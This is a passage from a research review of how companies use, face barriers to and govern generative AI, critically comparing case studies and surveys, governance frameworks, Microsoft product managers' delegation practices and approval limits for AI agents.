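The interviews also miss personal uses, such as asking the company's assistant for a holiday recipe, because employees have little reason to mention them to a researcher. Counts and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of Copilot Chat use is personal. The table compares the main uses in the case studies with those in the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Chat and Codex.

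| Use | Interviews and observation | Usage records |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing text | Customer emails at GMT, first drafts at the German electronics manufacturer | Leading use of ChatGPT Enterprise and Copilot Chat |
| Looking up information | Technical questions from German developers | One of the two largest categories in Copilot Chat |
| Writing and checking code | Software companies, Husqvarna | Main use of Codex |
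| Planning and developing ideas | Product owners in Germany | Planning common in ChatGPT Enterprise, small share of Copilot Chat |
| Handing whole tasks to an agent | SoftHouse, Husqvarna | 17.3% of organisations' active users used Codex |
| Financial and tax questions | Not a main use in any case | Common in ChatGPT Enterprise, especially in finance and insurance |
| Personal requests | Not reported | About 10% of Copilot Chat use |
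| Work on private accounts | Dinoco, Insight Inc. | Not covered by company accounts |
| Chatbots for readers | VG, Aftonbladet | Not covered |
| AI built into a company's own software | Reading specifications at SterTech | Not covered |

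## Which barriers recur, and whether surveys confirm them

Evidence on what keeps employees from using generative AI more comes from interviews and surveys, because usage records show only what employees do with it. The table covers eight barriers and seven of the case studies, and marks a barrier only where a study reports it.

| Barrier | Seven software organisations | Three German organisations | TV 2 | Four newsrooms | Husqvarna | Energy company | 16 organisations in seven countries |
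|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear direction from leaders | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Data privacy | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Legislation | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Lack of skills or training | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Resistance | Possible | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Inaccurate output | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Poor fit with existing systems or data | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
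| Cost | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

A company with a dash may still have had the problem. The energy company, for example, was still looking for uses, so its staff had little reason to complain about wrong answers from tools they had not yet adopted. SterTech is missing from the table because the study of it describes what helped the company find further uses, not what held it back.

Inaccurate output and poor fit with existing systems each appear in five of the seven studies. Data privacy and legislation appear only in the software cases and in the mixed sample of 16 organisations, probably because of the kind of work involved. Developers often handle code that belongs to a client, whereas the journalists who made the Norwegian election quizzes worked largely with public party programmes.

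Only one study reports cost as a barrier. Most interviewees in the other studies did not pay for the tools themselves, and many worked for large companies that had already bought them.

### Sixteen organisations in one column

The last column comes from Rathnayake and colleagues' March 2026 study. Their 18 interviews covered organisations in Finland, the Netherlands, the United States, India, Australia, Sri Lanka and the United Arab Emirates. The 16 organisations span six industries according to the abstract, but nine according to the methods section. This unexplained difference makes it harder to judge how varied the sample was.

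The column is full partly because a barrier gets a mark if it is mentioned in any one of the 16 organisations. If each company had a 20% chance of facing a particular barrier, independently of the other companies, a study of 16 companies would have a 97% chance of finding it, compared with 20% for a study of one. Rathnayake and colleagues call resistance one of the most cited barriers but don't say how many organisations reported it or any other barrier.

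The interviews are more useful for showing what these barriers involve in practice. One organisation replacing its old systems needed more than 90 connections between them and had completed a quarter to a third. Another interviewee found Microsoft's Copilot fairly expensive, "especially when scaling it across an organization". Smaller firms often lacked in-house experts and had to choose between hiring someone and paying an outside supplier.

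Some organisations faced too much enthusiasm as well as too little. Clients asked for AI where it was unsuitable, and one interviewee expected turning them down to be the biggest challenge. Management could also be a barrier, because it either did not see the value of generative AI or saw AI as a short-term tool. One interviewee had to win over everyone in advance, "especially the directors".

### Clear rules and workable rules

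The case evidence on whether clear rules help seems mixed. GMT, the German software firm, had the most detailed guideline of the three organisations Neumann and colleagues studied, but its requirement for two approvals by email looked unworkable. Yet staff at Insight Inc., which had no formal guideline, wanted one, as did many people at TV 2. Rathnayake and colleagues also count unclear governance as a barrier.

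Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate how clear a rule is from how much work it causes. "Never enter a customer's name" and "Two people must approve every piece of code by email" are both clear, but only the second takes a lot of time to follow. "Use AI responsibly" takes no time, but employees have to guess what the company will accept. Employees in these studies asked for clear rules, and the trouble at GMT came from the extra work its rules caused.

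Survey data link employers' support to the use of generative AI, but they do not establish that a lack of support is a barrier. In Giray and colleagues' survey of 204 software professionals, 74% of those who used generative AI said their organisation supported its use in some way, while 71% of those who did not use it said their organisation gave no support. Support may encourage use, but employers may also buy tools and write guidelines because their staff have already started using generative AI.

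In the same survey, support was higher at the largest organisations, but use was lower. At organisations with more than 2,500 employees, 84% of respondents reported support and 77% reported use, compared with 67% and 88% at organisations with 251 to 2,500 employees. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*, which surveyed 109 software professionals, most of them in Germany, reports a larger gap in use. At companies with 10 to 99 employees, 93% of respondents used AI to generate code at least weekly, compared with between 31% and 50% at companies with 1,000 or more.

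Strict rules could explain the lower use at large companies, since interviewees there said company policies prohibited public language models. Large companies may also have older and more complicated software, which AI handles less well. Only about 15 of the 109 respondents worked at companies with 10 to 99 employees, so a few different answers would have changed the 93% figure noticeably.

### When reluctance counts as resistance

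Findings on resistance also differ. Rathnayake and colleagues often heard about it, while the researchers who studied SoftHouse, the Danish software company, found little opposition to AI itself. Kemell and colleagues described resistance only as a potential challenge.

Part of the difference may come from how researchers label barriers. An interviewee in the study by Rathnayake and colleagues said that coworkers did not dislike generative AI but were comfortable with their existing tools. When the company introduced GitHub Copilot, they often objected to the changed interface, not to the assistant. A researcher could label this as resistance, poor fit with existing systems or lack of training.

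The barriers reported also depend on who describes them. A manager who sees that half of her team is not using a new tool may conclude that they are resisting it. The team members might say that a client prohibits it, that they have no time to learn it, or that it has given them wrong answers.

### Two surveys of managers

Case studies can show that a barrier exists, and surveys can test whether companies that report more of it also use AI less. Hughes, Davies and colleagues did both in *Beyond the hype*. They first interviewed 14 mid-level employees in Britain and Australia and grouped the answers using the technology, organisation and environment (TOE) framework. In December 2024 they surveyed 304 managers recruited through the online research platform Prolific. About 35% of them lived in North America, 23% in Africa and 20% in Europe.

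The survey covered the benefits of generative AI, how complex it was to fit into existing systems and work, staff skills, government influence and "change capacity", the organisation's ability to adapt how it works. Hughes and colleagues then estimated how each factor related to how often the managers used generative AI.

In *Unlocking the potential of generative artificial intelligence*, Pokar (2026) used the same framework to survey 778 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 85% of whom were managers or executives. Pokar reports that the survey took place between January 2022 and April 2023. Several questions are about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so either those answers came from the last few months of the survey or the reported dates are wrong.

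The table gives standardised effects. An effect of 0.39 means that, if the other factors were equal, respondents who rated a factor one standard deviation higher scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on AI use. A standard deviation is roughly a typical difference between respondents.

| Factor | 304 managers, several continents | 778 respondents, German-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0.34 | 0.28 |
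| Staff skills or organisational readiness | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Leadership and strategy | Not tested separately | 0.22 |
| Complexity | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Regulation or outside influences | −0.12, not significant | 0.12, not significant |

In both surveys, complexity was associated with lower use, but benefits and the organisation's own abilities had stronger effects. Neither survey found a clear effect of regulation or other outside influences. Pokar also found no significant difference between companies with fewer than 2,000 employees and larger ones.

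### How the capacity for change alters other barriers

Hughes and colleagues found that complexity and skills mattered less in organisations with a high capacity for change.

Both insurers introduce an AI tool that summarises claims, and 80 handlers at each start using it. Each insurer then connects the tool to its old claims database, which makes the tool harder to use. At the first insurer, a team that regularly improves procedures writes a simple routine for the new steps, and five handlers stop using the tool. The second insurer leaves its handlers to cope on their own, and 25 stop.

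Suppose also that half of the handlers at each insurer are skilled with AI. At the second insurer, 45 of the 50 skilled handlers still use the tool but only 10 of the other 50 do, because handlers have to work around the difficulties themselves. At the first insurer, 45 of the skilled handlers and 30 of the others use it, because everyone can follow the routine. Skill still helps at the first insurer, but use depends on it less.

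The survey is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. A one-point rise in complexity was associated with an estimated fall in use of 0.37 points where the capacity for change was low and 0.11 points where it was high. Both estimates have wide margins of error and neither differs significantly from zero, although the difference between them does. Adding the capacity for change to the calculation explained only about two percentage points more of the variation in use.

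This capacity is hard to separate from skills, because managers who rated one highly usually rated the other highly too. One of the two questions about this capacity asked whether the organisation could easily adapt to changes driven by generative AI. A manager whose company already uses AI successfully is likely to say yes, whether the adaptability or the successful use came first.

The paper is also inconsistent. In one section its model explains about 41% of the variation in use, and in another 68%. It describes benefits as the strongest influence, although staff skills have a larger effect in its results.

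### What the managers' surveys measured

The similarity between the two surveys is less convincing once we look at the questions.

Hughes and colleagues measured adoption by how often the manager personally used generative AI, so the survey can't show what stops a company from building AI into its processes. A head of logistics who asks a chatbot for help every day counts as a heavy user even if the warehouse's processes haven't changed.

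Pokar's measure of adoption is broader, but it overlaps with the factors meant to explain it. It includes a question about how widespread generative AI was in the respondent's department, while the readiness measure includes one about how widespread it was in the company. Answers to such similar questions are usually correlated, so part of the large effect of readiness comes from this overlap. The benefits measure has the same problem because it includes a question about how much AI had already changed the respondent's daily routine.

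The result for complexity is also hard to interpret. Pokar measured complexity by asking how satisfied people were with ChatGPT's user-friendliness and results. Neither question measures how difficult it is to connect a language model to a company's stock database, and the second is about accuracy.

Many answers were also missing, and Pokar filled each gap with the average for that question. Some questions had as few as 154 complete answers. With 778 respondents, about four in five values for such a question would be the same filled-in average.

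The surveys are weakest on legislation. Hughes and colleagues asked how far government procedure affected the use of generative AI and how far government incentives drove it. A subsidy and a legal restriction should have opposite effects, so a score that combines the two questions measures neither effect well. Pokar asked respondents how well prepared their industry was, whether the AI Act would strengthen or weaken Europe as a location for AI, and whether they knew what was in it. None of these questions measures whether the Act has delayed projects.

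Regulation showed no clear effect overall, but it may still have been a barrier for the companies that named it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that rules were still changing or not yet enforced, and that their effect may grow. They also interviewed people in strictly regulated industries who had to meet high standards of accuracy, and an average across all industries can hide a large effect in a few.

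### Skills, training and checking in software work

Neither survey of managers tested accuracy separately. The two surveys of software professionals come closer to it, and both date from 2025.

Giray and colleagues asked users to describe their difficulties in their own words. Of the 130 who answered, 48% mentioned wrong or invented output, 31% had trouble writing prompts and 26% mentioned the effort of checking. About 12% said the tools failed to understand the context. Only 5% reported no difficulties.

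The German survey instead asked people to rate 14 challenges from one to five. Invented facts had the highest average, 3.4, followed by the model's limited knowledge of the company's code, at 3.3. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the second challenge, which it describes as limited awareness of the project, the most significant barrier. The averages are so close that the order hardly matters. One problem can also cause the other, because a model without access to the company's code may invent functions that don't exist.

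These ratings may well be too high for late 2026. According to the paper, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software and data, became popular around the time the survey closed and was already easing some of the problems.

Checking takes time even when the output is correct. One respondent in the German survey said fixing bugs took longer than before "because you are not fixing your own code". People who distrusted AI output more tended to report smaller gains in speed. Distrust may have made them check more and work more slowly, or they may have begun to distrust the tools after gaining little from them.

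The evidence on skills is more mixed. In the survey by Giray and colleagues, 23% of non-users said they lacked the skills or time to use generative AI, which was the most common reason. Only 38 people answered this question, so that is about nine people. The category also combines two problems. Training helps people who don't know how to use the tool, but it takes more time from people who are already too busy.

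A lack of formal education does not seem to hold people back from using AI. In the German survey, heavy users made up 42% of the sample. They tended to have less formal education than the other respondents and to work at smaller companies. They also reported larger productivity gains, although enthusiasm for AI may have influenced both their use and their answers.

Employers were much more likely to provide tools than training. About 65% of respondents to Giray and colleagues' survey received support from their organisation. Of these, 81% had access to tools, 45% were offered training and 41% had policies or guidelines, so about three in ten of all 204 respondents were offered training. The three German organisations likewise gave their software teams no practical training. But the survey doesn't show whether training would have reduced the number of wrong answers or the time spent checking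 them.

### How the studies compare

The case studies differ greatly in how closely they examined each organisation.

| Case study | Organisations | Interviews | Interviews per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 organisations in seven countries | 16 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Seven software organisations | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Four newsrooms | 4 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Three German organisations | 3 | 17 | 5.7 |
| TV 2 | 1 | 17 | 17 |
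| SoftHouse | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Husqvarna | 1 | 25 | 25 |

Rathnayake and colleagues conducted about one interview per organisation. They could find out whether the same complaint came up in different countries and industries, but could not check it with a second person in the same organisation. At TV 2, 17 interviews and a staff survey showed that one editorial unit used AI far more than another, so a single interview with the head of either unit would have given a misleading picture of the company. But because that study covered only TV 2, we can't tell which of the company's problems are peculiar to it.

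Interviewing more people doesn't help much if they all have a stake in the project. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, researchers invited ten senior professionals from four companies who were already involved in generative AI initiatives. In each session, the companies presented those initiatives and the participants then discussed them as a group. Such people know the technical obstacles well, but someone who chose a tool may find it easier to blame cautious lawyers or reluctant colleagues than her own choice, and may be less frank in front of other companies.

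At SoftHouse and the energy company, the researchers found their interviewees through the person in charge of AI, so opponents of AI were less likely to be interviewed there too. The Husqvarna study did include sceptics.

Companies also decide whether to take part in case studies. One that worries a lot about confidentiality may refuse to have its staff recorded, so the case studies could understate data privacy as a barrier. A company whose project has just failed may refuse too, and the cause of that failure will then be missing from the table.

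The surveys avoid some of these problems but add others. In both surveys of managers, each manager rated the barriers and reported AI use at a single point in time. A manager who finds AI complicated will probably use it less, but one who hardly uses it may also call it complicated because she has never learned how it works. Hughes and colleagues tested whether a general tendency to answer positively could explain their results and found no sign of it, but this test can't show whether the perceived barriers or the low use came first.

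All four surveys rely on opinions. "Complexity" means how complex respondents think the technology is, not how many systems have to be connected. Rathnayake and colleagues studied an organisation that had to make more than 90 connections. That count is a more concrete measure, and a researcher could check a year later how many of the connections were finished.

### Why the most common complaint may not matter most

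How often people report a barrier depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the German survey, 47% rated data privacy and security as very or extremely challenging. When Giray and colleagues asked users an open question, only about 4% mentioned security and 2% privacy. The two groups worked under different laws, but the question format must also have played a part. Seeing "data privacy" on a list may remind a respondent of a serious concern that she would not have mentioned in answer to an open question, when she was thinking about yesterday's faulty code.

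Prompting, by contrast, seems to be a common but mild problem. Almost a third of the users surveyed by Giray and colleagues mentioned it, but German respondents rated the time it takes as one of the least serious of the 14 challenges.

Surveys of users also miss the barriers that stop people from becoming users. In the survey by Giray and colleagues, 13% of those who did not use generative AI gave security as a reason, roughly three times the share of users who named it as a difficulty. Another 10% cited regulation or company policy. These percentages represent only about five and four people, but the same reasoning applies to larger groups. If a bank bans AI for anything involving customer data, its staff won't discover how badly the tools work with its old database, so they won't report that problem.

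A barrier that only one person reports can also matter more than one that many people report. Suppose 60 employees at a company each say they lose half an hour a week to clumsy prompts, a total of 30 hours. Only the head of complaints mentions that the AI assistant can't read past orders, which would save her department 80 hours a week. Counting mentions would rank prompting first by 60 to one, but connecting the order system would save more than twice as much time as fixing the prompts.

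At the energy company, for example, interviewees complained most often about manual work, but the lack of usable historical data did more to determine which uses the company could start with.

The best way to test whether a barrier matters is to remove it and see whether use increases. SoftHouse replaced its coding assistant after engineers complained about the code, but still missed its adoption target. The main reasons the researchers gave for limited use included compliance rules and a lack of time to experiment, which a better assistant does little to address.

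## How companies govern its use

Governance is the rules, roles and checks a company uses to decide which AI tools people may use, what they may use them for, and who is responsible for the results. Companies can make these decisions centrally or leave them to teams and individual employees, and most of the cases combine the two. At SoftHouse, compliance rules limited AI use more than opposition did, while staff at TV 2 and Insight Inc. wanted clearer rules.

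| Decision | Central control | Local discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools | Compliance and top management chose licences at Dinoco | Employees at TV 2 largely chose their own |
| Which data | GMT banned AI use on code with encryption keys or personal data | Staff at Insight Inc. relied on their own judgement |
| Which tasks | TV 2 does not, as a rule, publish AI-generated pictures | Staff at the German electronics manufacturer largely decided |
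| Who approves a new use | An AI board, at some large companies | The project team |
| Who reviews the output | Two authorised people at GMT | Dagbladet's quiz maker devised his own check |
| Who answers for errors | The responsible editor, in Norwegian media | The individual journalist, at a Chinese newsroom without an official policy |

Central control makes most sense where one person's mistake can harm the whole company. If an employee leaks a client's data, the client will blame the company, no matter how much freedom her team had. Reviewing AI output usually requires local knowledge. A salesperson who has to meet the most important delivery date in a tender can tell whether a summary has left it out, but a compliance officer can't.

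Choosing a tool requires legal knowledge to check the supplier's contract, and input from users, because only they can say whether the tool helps them. At Dinoco, where compliance and management chose the tools, developers used ChatGPT in their "private time".

The decisions also depend on each other. An employee who hears that the company has approved Copilot may assume she can use it for salary data unless somebody tells her which data the approval covers.

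### A framework with five dimensions

In *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, Schneider and colleagues organise such decisions into a framework. They started with 58 articles, compared their findings with older frameworks for AI governance, and searched for more literature where they saw gaps. The current version covers research up to August 2026. The table applies the framework's five dimensions to the invented building-materials wholesaler, which now wants to use its AI assistant for customer complaints.

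| Dimension | What it covers | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedents | Existing conditions, such as culture, skills, strategy, industry and law | Staff already polish emails with AI; complaints contain names and addresses |
| Scope | What the company has to govern: data, models, systems, people and the organisation | Complaint letters, the assistant, the clerks who write prompts, the supplier |
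| Mechanisms | Roles, procedures, training and communication, technical controls | A named owner, a list of permitted data, a filter that blocks bank details |
| Targets | Measurable properties the company wants | At most one wrong price in 1,000 replies |
| Consequences | Later effects on performance, risk and people | Faster replies, fewer disputes |

It is easy to confuse a target, such as fewer wrong prices, with its consequence, such as fewer disputes. The wholesaler can count wrong prices within a week, but it may have to wait a year to see whether disputes have fallen. By then, a new delivery firm could explain any fall.

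An earlier framework by some of the same researchers covered data, models, systems and organisations. They added people because an employee can change what a generative AI system does just by writing a different prompt.

The framework is useful as a checklist, but Schneider and colleagues drew it from the literature and did not test it in companies. They acknowledge that it does not explain how to apply the dimensions in practice. It also gives a small firm no guidance on which of its many items to deal with first. The abstract stresses the needs of international businesses, but the introduction contains what looks like a reviewer's comment left in by mistake, which objects that the framework would suit a domestic company almost unchanged.

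### From drafting to deciding

The framework's central claim is that the scope of governance is "endogenous to use", meaning that how employees use generative AI partly determines what the company has to govern. A company that buys a system to predict machine failures knows its purpose in advance, whereas a general assistant has no fixed purpose. Users can change the assistant's behaviour and risks with a prompt, an uploaded document or a customised version shared with colleagues, even though the underlying model stays the same. Schneider and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which may be acceptable for improving a marketing text but not for a patent application, where a leak could expose an invention.

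Suppose the wholesaler approves its assistant for drafting replies to complaints. In January, a clerk decides whether a customer gets a refund, and the assistant writes the letter. In March, she starts asking it to summarise long complaints first. In April, she uploads the refund policy and asks which paragraph applies. In May, she saves a prompt that produces a refund recommendation and a finished letter, and shares it with four colleagues.

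By August, the five clerks accept 98% of the assistant's recommendations, often without reading the complaint. The company's register still lists the assistant under "drafting letters". The clerks comply with a rule requiring human review because a person still presses "send", but in practice the assistant may be deciding who gets a refund.

The acceptance rate alone does not prove that the assistant's recommendations are influencing clerks, because the recommendations could be good. The wholesaler could find out by hiding the recommendation in a random tenth of cases until the clerk has recorded her own decision. If clerks disagree with the assistant in 12% of those cases but overrule it in only 2% of the others, its recommendations are influencing them. Requiring a person to review the output would not reveal this difference.

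Schneider and colleagues describe the same tension more generally. AI output can influence which information people find credible, even when a human expert formally has the right to decide.

The contrast between generative AI and older software can be overstated. An employee can turn a spreadsheet of customer addresses into a crude credit rating by adding two columns, and companies have had to deal with such improvised tools for decades. Generative AI makes repurposing a tool much easier, since the employee needs no formulas and can share the new version in a minute.

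Their remedy is to monitor the scope continually and revise the rules when it changes. Changes in use can alter the scope, and so can suppliers, who may retire a model after less than a year. A saved prompt may then work differently with the model's successor. Schneider and colleagues cite a proposal to write rules at different levels, with stable basic values and specific rules that change more often. For example, the wholesaler could keep the rule "a person decides on refunds" for years and revise its list of approved prompts every month.

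### What Microsoft's product managers hand over

In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) studied how product managers at Microsoft make these choices. Product managers connect business goals and users' needs with the work of developers. Between April and June 2025, the researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division. Of these, 885 responded, and the researchers interviewed 15 of them.

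Of the product managers who did not supervise others, 73% used generative AI to draft or refine documents and 52% to summarise them. Only 12% used it for prototypes or code. They were happy to hand over tasks such as formatting and meeting notes, but many kept for themselves the work they considered central to their profession. A former journalist, for example, did not want AI to dilute their writing. Colleagues' attitudes also mattered, and one participant felt discouraged by "anti-AI" people on the team.

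Accountability also limited what product managers handed over to AI. One participant had AI write a newsletter that went out under the participant's name, but said "it's now responsible but I am still accountable", since readers would blame the participant for a mistake. Another could not trust the output without a quick way to check it. If people delegate on this basis, they will keep doing a task themselves when it takes 10 minutes to write and 20 to check, however good the AI is.

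People who feel accountable for AI output do not always check it. While 67% said they were aware of ethical issues such as bias and misinformation, only 49% regularly took steps to deal with them. One participant suspected colleagues of passing on AI text without revising it, and had to spend a lot of time improving it.

The study also includes a real case, performance reviews, in which help with drafting comes close to making a decision. Most of the managers who described using AI for managerial work used it in some way for their employees' reviews. Some had it reword their feedback, which need not affect the judgement. Others had it summarise feedback from colleagues, and one used it to confirm whether employees had delivered on their main priorities, hoping to reduce the manager's own bias. Ulloa and colleagues do not report any manager letting AI choose the rating, but a summary that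 omits a colleague's praise could affect the rating even if the manager writes every word of the final review.

Microsoft is an unusual employer because it sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them. One manager in four mentioned pressure from leadership to increase use. Most of the researchers also worked at Microsoft, which may have made some participants less frank. Participants' reports of how often they used AI correlated only moderately with the Copilot logs (0.37). The study shows how product managers think about accountability, but not what Microsoft does when an AI error causes harm.

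### From pilots to shared systems

A product manager can decide alone whether to use generative AI for a newsletter, but when several departments want to use the same system, someone has to decide which version the company will support. That decision often falls to enterprise architects, who track how a company's processes, data and IT systems fit together. *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (Ettinger, 2025) examines their role through 16 interviews from November and December 2024, mostly with architects at large organisations.

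Few of these organisations had large-scale uses in regular operation, and most of their projects were internal. One interviewee described a "massive sort of sprawl", with many people doing things independently. For example, three departments might each build a tool to summarise contracts, and the company would then have to maintain and secure all three.

The organisations tried to control their use of generative AI in several ways. Some kept an inventory of uses and grouped similar ones to spot duplicates and choose which to develop further. One technology company put ideas through an incubation phase and then sent them to an AI board. It also had a catalogue of finished uses that units could have set up on their own platforms. Other companies also had their legal departments assess each use.

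Both decentralised and centralised organisation had drawbacks. Where business units were largely independent, group-level architects often held the AI expertise but had no comprehensive plan for spreading it. Units also stored data in different ways, which made a shared system harder to build. Centralised teams tended to focus on compliance and reporting, and did less to develop new uses.

Ettinger concludes that architects should join projects earlier and have more strategic influence. This may be right, but he worked for SAP LeanIX, which sells enterprise architecture software, and he recruited mainly from its customers. In most cases he heard from one person per company, and he did not compare projects that involved architects early with projects that did not. The thesis also cites a 2024 survey by SAP LeanIX, which sells governance tools and so has an interest in showing that companies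 need them. In that survey, 80% of companies used generative AI but only 20% had a coherent governance framework.

### Do reviews delay projects?

Some of Ettinger's interviewees thought colleagues left enterprise architects out of projects because they expected the architects to slow things down. One said that others sometimes saw the architects as "the bad guys". An AI specialist at a technology company was "still confused about what enterprise architecture is", so some projects may have left architects out because nobody knew what they did.

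If a review board meets once a month, a request waits about two weeks on average before anyone discusses it, even when the discussion takes ten minutes. A German healthcare company in Ettinger's study avoided some of this delay by defining which uses management had to see and which a project could decide for itself. If a company receives 60 requests a year and project teams settle the 50 low-risk ones within a day, each of those avoids a wait of about two weeks, and the board has six times as long to discuss each of the other ten.

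The 2026 studies show that checks can delay a project, but they do not establish how much time companies lose overall. Schneider and colleagues note that human oversight may reduce legal risks but make tasks take longer. One safety-regulated company kept experimental agents out of regular use, which a survey might count as a delayed project even though it may have been the right decision. To judge a review process fairly, a company would have to record the errors it prevented as well as the time it took.

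### Published principles and enforced rules

Companies are much more willing to publish their principles than their internal procedures. Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, collected 160 documents from companies in 14 sectors and analysed them partly by counting words. Privacy came up 227 times in legal technology and services alone, while disclosure came up only 14 times in all the documents.

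Not all of the material that the paper calls "guidelines and policy statements" fits that description. If a company had no official guideline, the researchers used other documents from its website or, if there were none, media interviews with its leaders. The collection includes an article about the head of Penguin Random House hoping that AI will help sell more books, and a case study on product descriptions for the sandal brand Havaianas. For the Brazilian advertising agency DPZ&T, it lists an article about Domino's Pizza, whose stock ticker is DPZ. At least three companies appear twice.

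A few documents describe rules for employees. JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT to protect financial information, whereas Mizuho, a Japanese bank, allowed 45,000 employees to use generative AI. Employees can learn from these decisions what they may do, but not from a promise to use AI transparently and fairly, unless the company turns that promise into something people can follow and check. The examples in the table are invented.

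| Published principle | Rule for employees | Evidence of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| "We protect our clients' data" | Do not enter client names in a public chatbot | The network blocks the site, and somebody follows up exceptions |
| "Humans stay in control" | A claims handler decides before seeing the AI's recommendation | The system records both decisions |
| "We are open about our use of AI" | State in each client report which sections AI drafted | A manager checks ten reports a month |

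Counting how often a document mentions privacy does not measure how well it protects clients. A brochure that mentions privacy ten times scores higher than a one-line ban on entering client names, although the ban probably protects clients more. Jiao and colleagues also left out companies with no guideline or statement, so their collection can't be used to estimate how common rules are.

One study describes a "troubling disconnect" between companies' claims of responsible AI and their practices. That is plausible, but the study's documents are weak evidence for it because the study did not observe how the companies applied their policies. The interviews at GMT are more informative on this point because researchers could ask employees how the company's guideline fitted with their work.

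### The claim of 451% more adoption

Advice on AI governance sometimes includes a striking figure, that organisations with an acceptable-use policy show 451% more adoption. Such a policy tells employees which tools, tasks and data the company permits. The figure comes from DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025). DORA is a research programme at Google that surveys software professionals. Its report estimates how several measures relate to adoption:

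| What the organisation does | Estimated difference in adoption |
|---|---|
| Communicates openly about its plans for AI | +11.4% |
| Encourages developers to use AI in their work | +27% |
| Addresses worries about AI's impact on jobs | +125% |
| Gives developers working time to learn | +131% |
| Has an acceptable-use policy | +451% |
| Has guidelines on security, privacy, or when and where to use AI | Uncertain, possibly lower in the short term |

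"Adoption" here means the respondent's estimate of the share of a team's work that AI had supported over the previous three months. The 451% increase is in that share, not in the number of people or companies using AI. It makes the share about five and a half times as large, so a team that started at 4% would reach 22%. Since no share can exceed 100%, the starting share must have been about 18% or lower.

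DORA simulated 4,000 scenarios to compare teams whose organisations had not taken a measure with teams whose organisations had adopted it thoroughly, but the chapter does not give the two shares behind the figure. The accompanying chart runs only from −100 to 100, so it must use a different unit, perhaps percentage points.

Even a correct estimate would not show that policies caused the difference. Companies may write a policy because their developers already use AI a lot. Managers who are keen on AI may also write a policy, buy good tools and set aside time for training, and the tools could account for most of the difference.

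For example, suppose AI supports 40% of the work in teams with a good coding assistant and 3% in teams without one, whether or not their company has a policy. If 90% of companies with a policy have bought the assistant, their average is 36.3%. If only 10% of companies without a policy have bought it, their average is 6.7%. Companies with a policy then show about 440% more adoption, but only because more of them have bought the assistant.

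Respondents also may not know whether their organisation has a policy on generative AI. Most of the developers DORA interviewed could not say for certain. Developers who use AI every day have more reason to look for the policy, or at least to remember it, so some of the difference could be between people who know about a policy and people who don't.

The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the 451%. An acceptable-use policy mostly states when and where employees may use AI, yet DORA is very unsure how such guidelines affect adoption. Respondents who reported "clear AI policies" may have been describing a general feeling that their employer approved of AI.

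DORA words the result fairly cautiously ("our survey suggests") and on the next page discusses the uncertainty about guidelines. Google, which sells AI tools to the companies that read this advice, announced the report in *DORA's new report* (Harvey, 2025). The announcement lists clear policies among its ways to "maximize AI adoption" and repeats the 451% figure without discussing that uncertainty.

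*How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that 90% of software professionals used AI by the time of DORA's next annual survey. A policy could therefore no longer win over many new users, though it might still affect how much people used AI. *The cost of ambiguity*, a later DORA work, makes the more modest claim that AI has more positive effects on individual effectiveness and organisational performance where the employer's position on AI is clear and well communicated. Google Cloud adds that this measure does not cover the policy's content, so a company that clearly forbids most tools could score as well as one that allows them. The result fits the finding that employees want to know where they stand, but it doesn't show which rules a company should write.

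A company with 40 software teams could test how a written policy affects the use of generative AI by giving all the teams the same tools and training, introducing the policy in 20 teams chosen at random, and comparing use between the two groups after three months.

### Rules for agents

Most rules in the case studies cover what employees type into a tool and who checks the answer. An AI agent can also look up records, change files and send messages, so the company has to decide which of these actions the agent may take without human approval.

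Schneider and colleagues offer only general guidance. They recommend monitoring more autonomous systems more closely, for example by filtering inputs and outputs. They also mention healthcare proposals for switching off the AI while the rest of the system keeps running. For accountability, they want companies to be able to trace an action to a person or organisation. They do not say which actions need a person's approval.

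In the case studies from 2026, some companies gave agents work that people could check, and backend developers at Husqvarna were reluctant to let an agent change a live database. Caution about actions that are hard to check or undo seems sensible, but the studies do not compare error rates with and without these limits.

Limits on single actions may not prevent large losses. Suppose a wholesaler lets an agent issue refunds of up to €50 without approval. If the agent misreads the refund policy one night and pays 300 customers €50 each, the company loses €15,000, although every payment was within the limit. A daily cap of €1,000 on total refunds would stop the agent after 20 payments.

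An employee who has to approve 200 small steps a day, however, will probably start approving them without reading. The wholesaler might do better to let the agent sort complaints on its own and ask for approval only before it pays out a large sum or closes a case.

AI may also take over part of the review. One Microsoft manager built an agent that checked texts for brevity and clarity, and asked colleagues to use it before sending texts for review. This saved the manager a lot of time and carried little risk, because the manager still read the texts. If the wholesaler had one agent write replies and another approve them, employees might never see a mistake that both agents made.

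Shared instructions make it harder to tell who is responsible for an error. The clerk who wrote the refund prompt might turn it into instructions for an agent, and a colleague might run that agent without reading them. If the instructions contained an old price limit, the clerk would have made the mistake, but the colleague would have started the agent, and their manager may not have approved the instructions or their use. The wholesaler could name an owner for each set of shared instructions, keep the old versions, and record who started the agent and which version it used. If the agent works under the colleague's login, the records may not show whether she or the agent issued the refund.

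## Whether companies can measure the benefit

The seven European software organisations found the benefits of generative AI hard to measure, as did developers at Dinoco, the German carmaker's software site. One reason is that time saved on a task may not improve the company's results. Rising use does not prove that a company is better off.

### How saved time disappears

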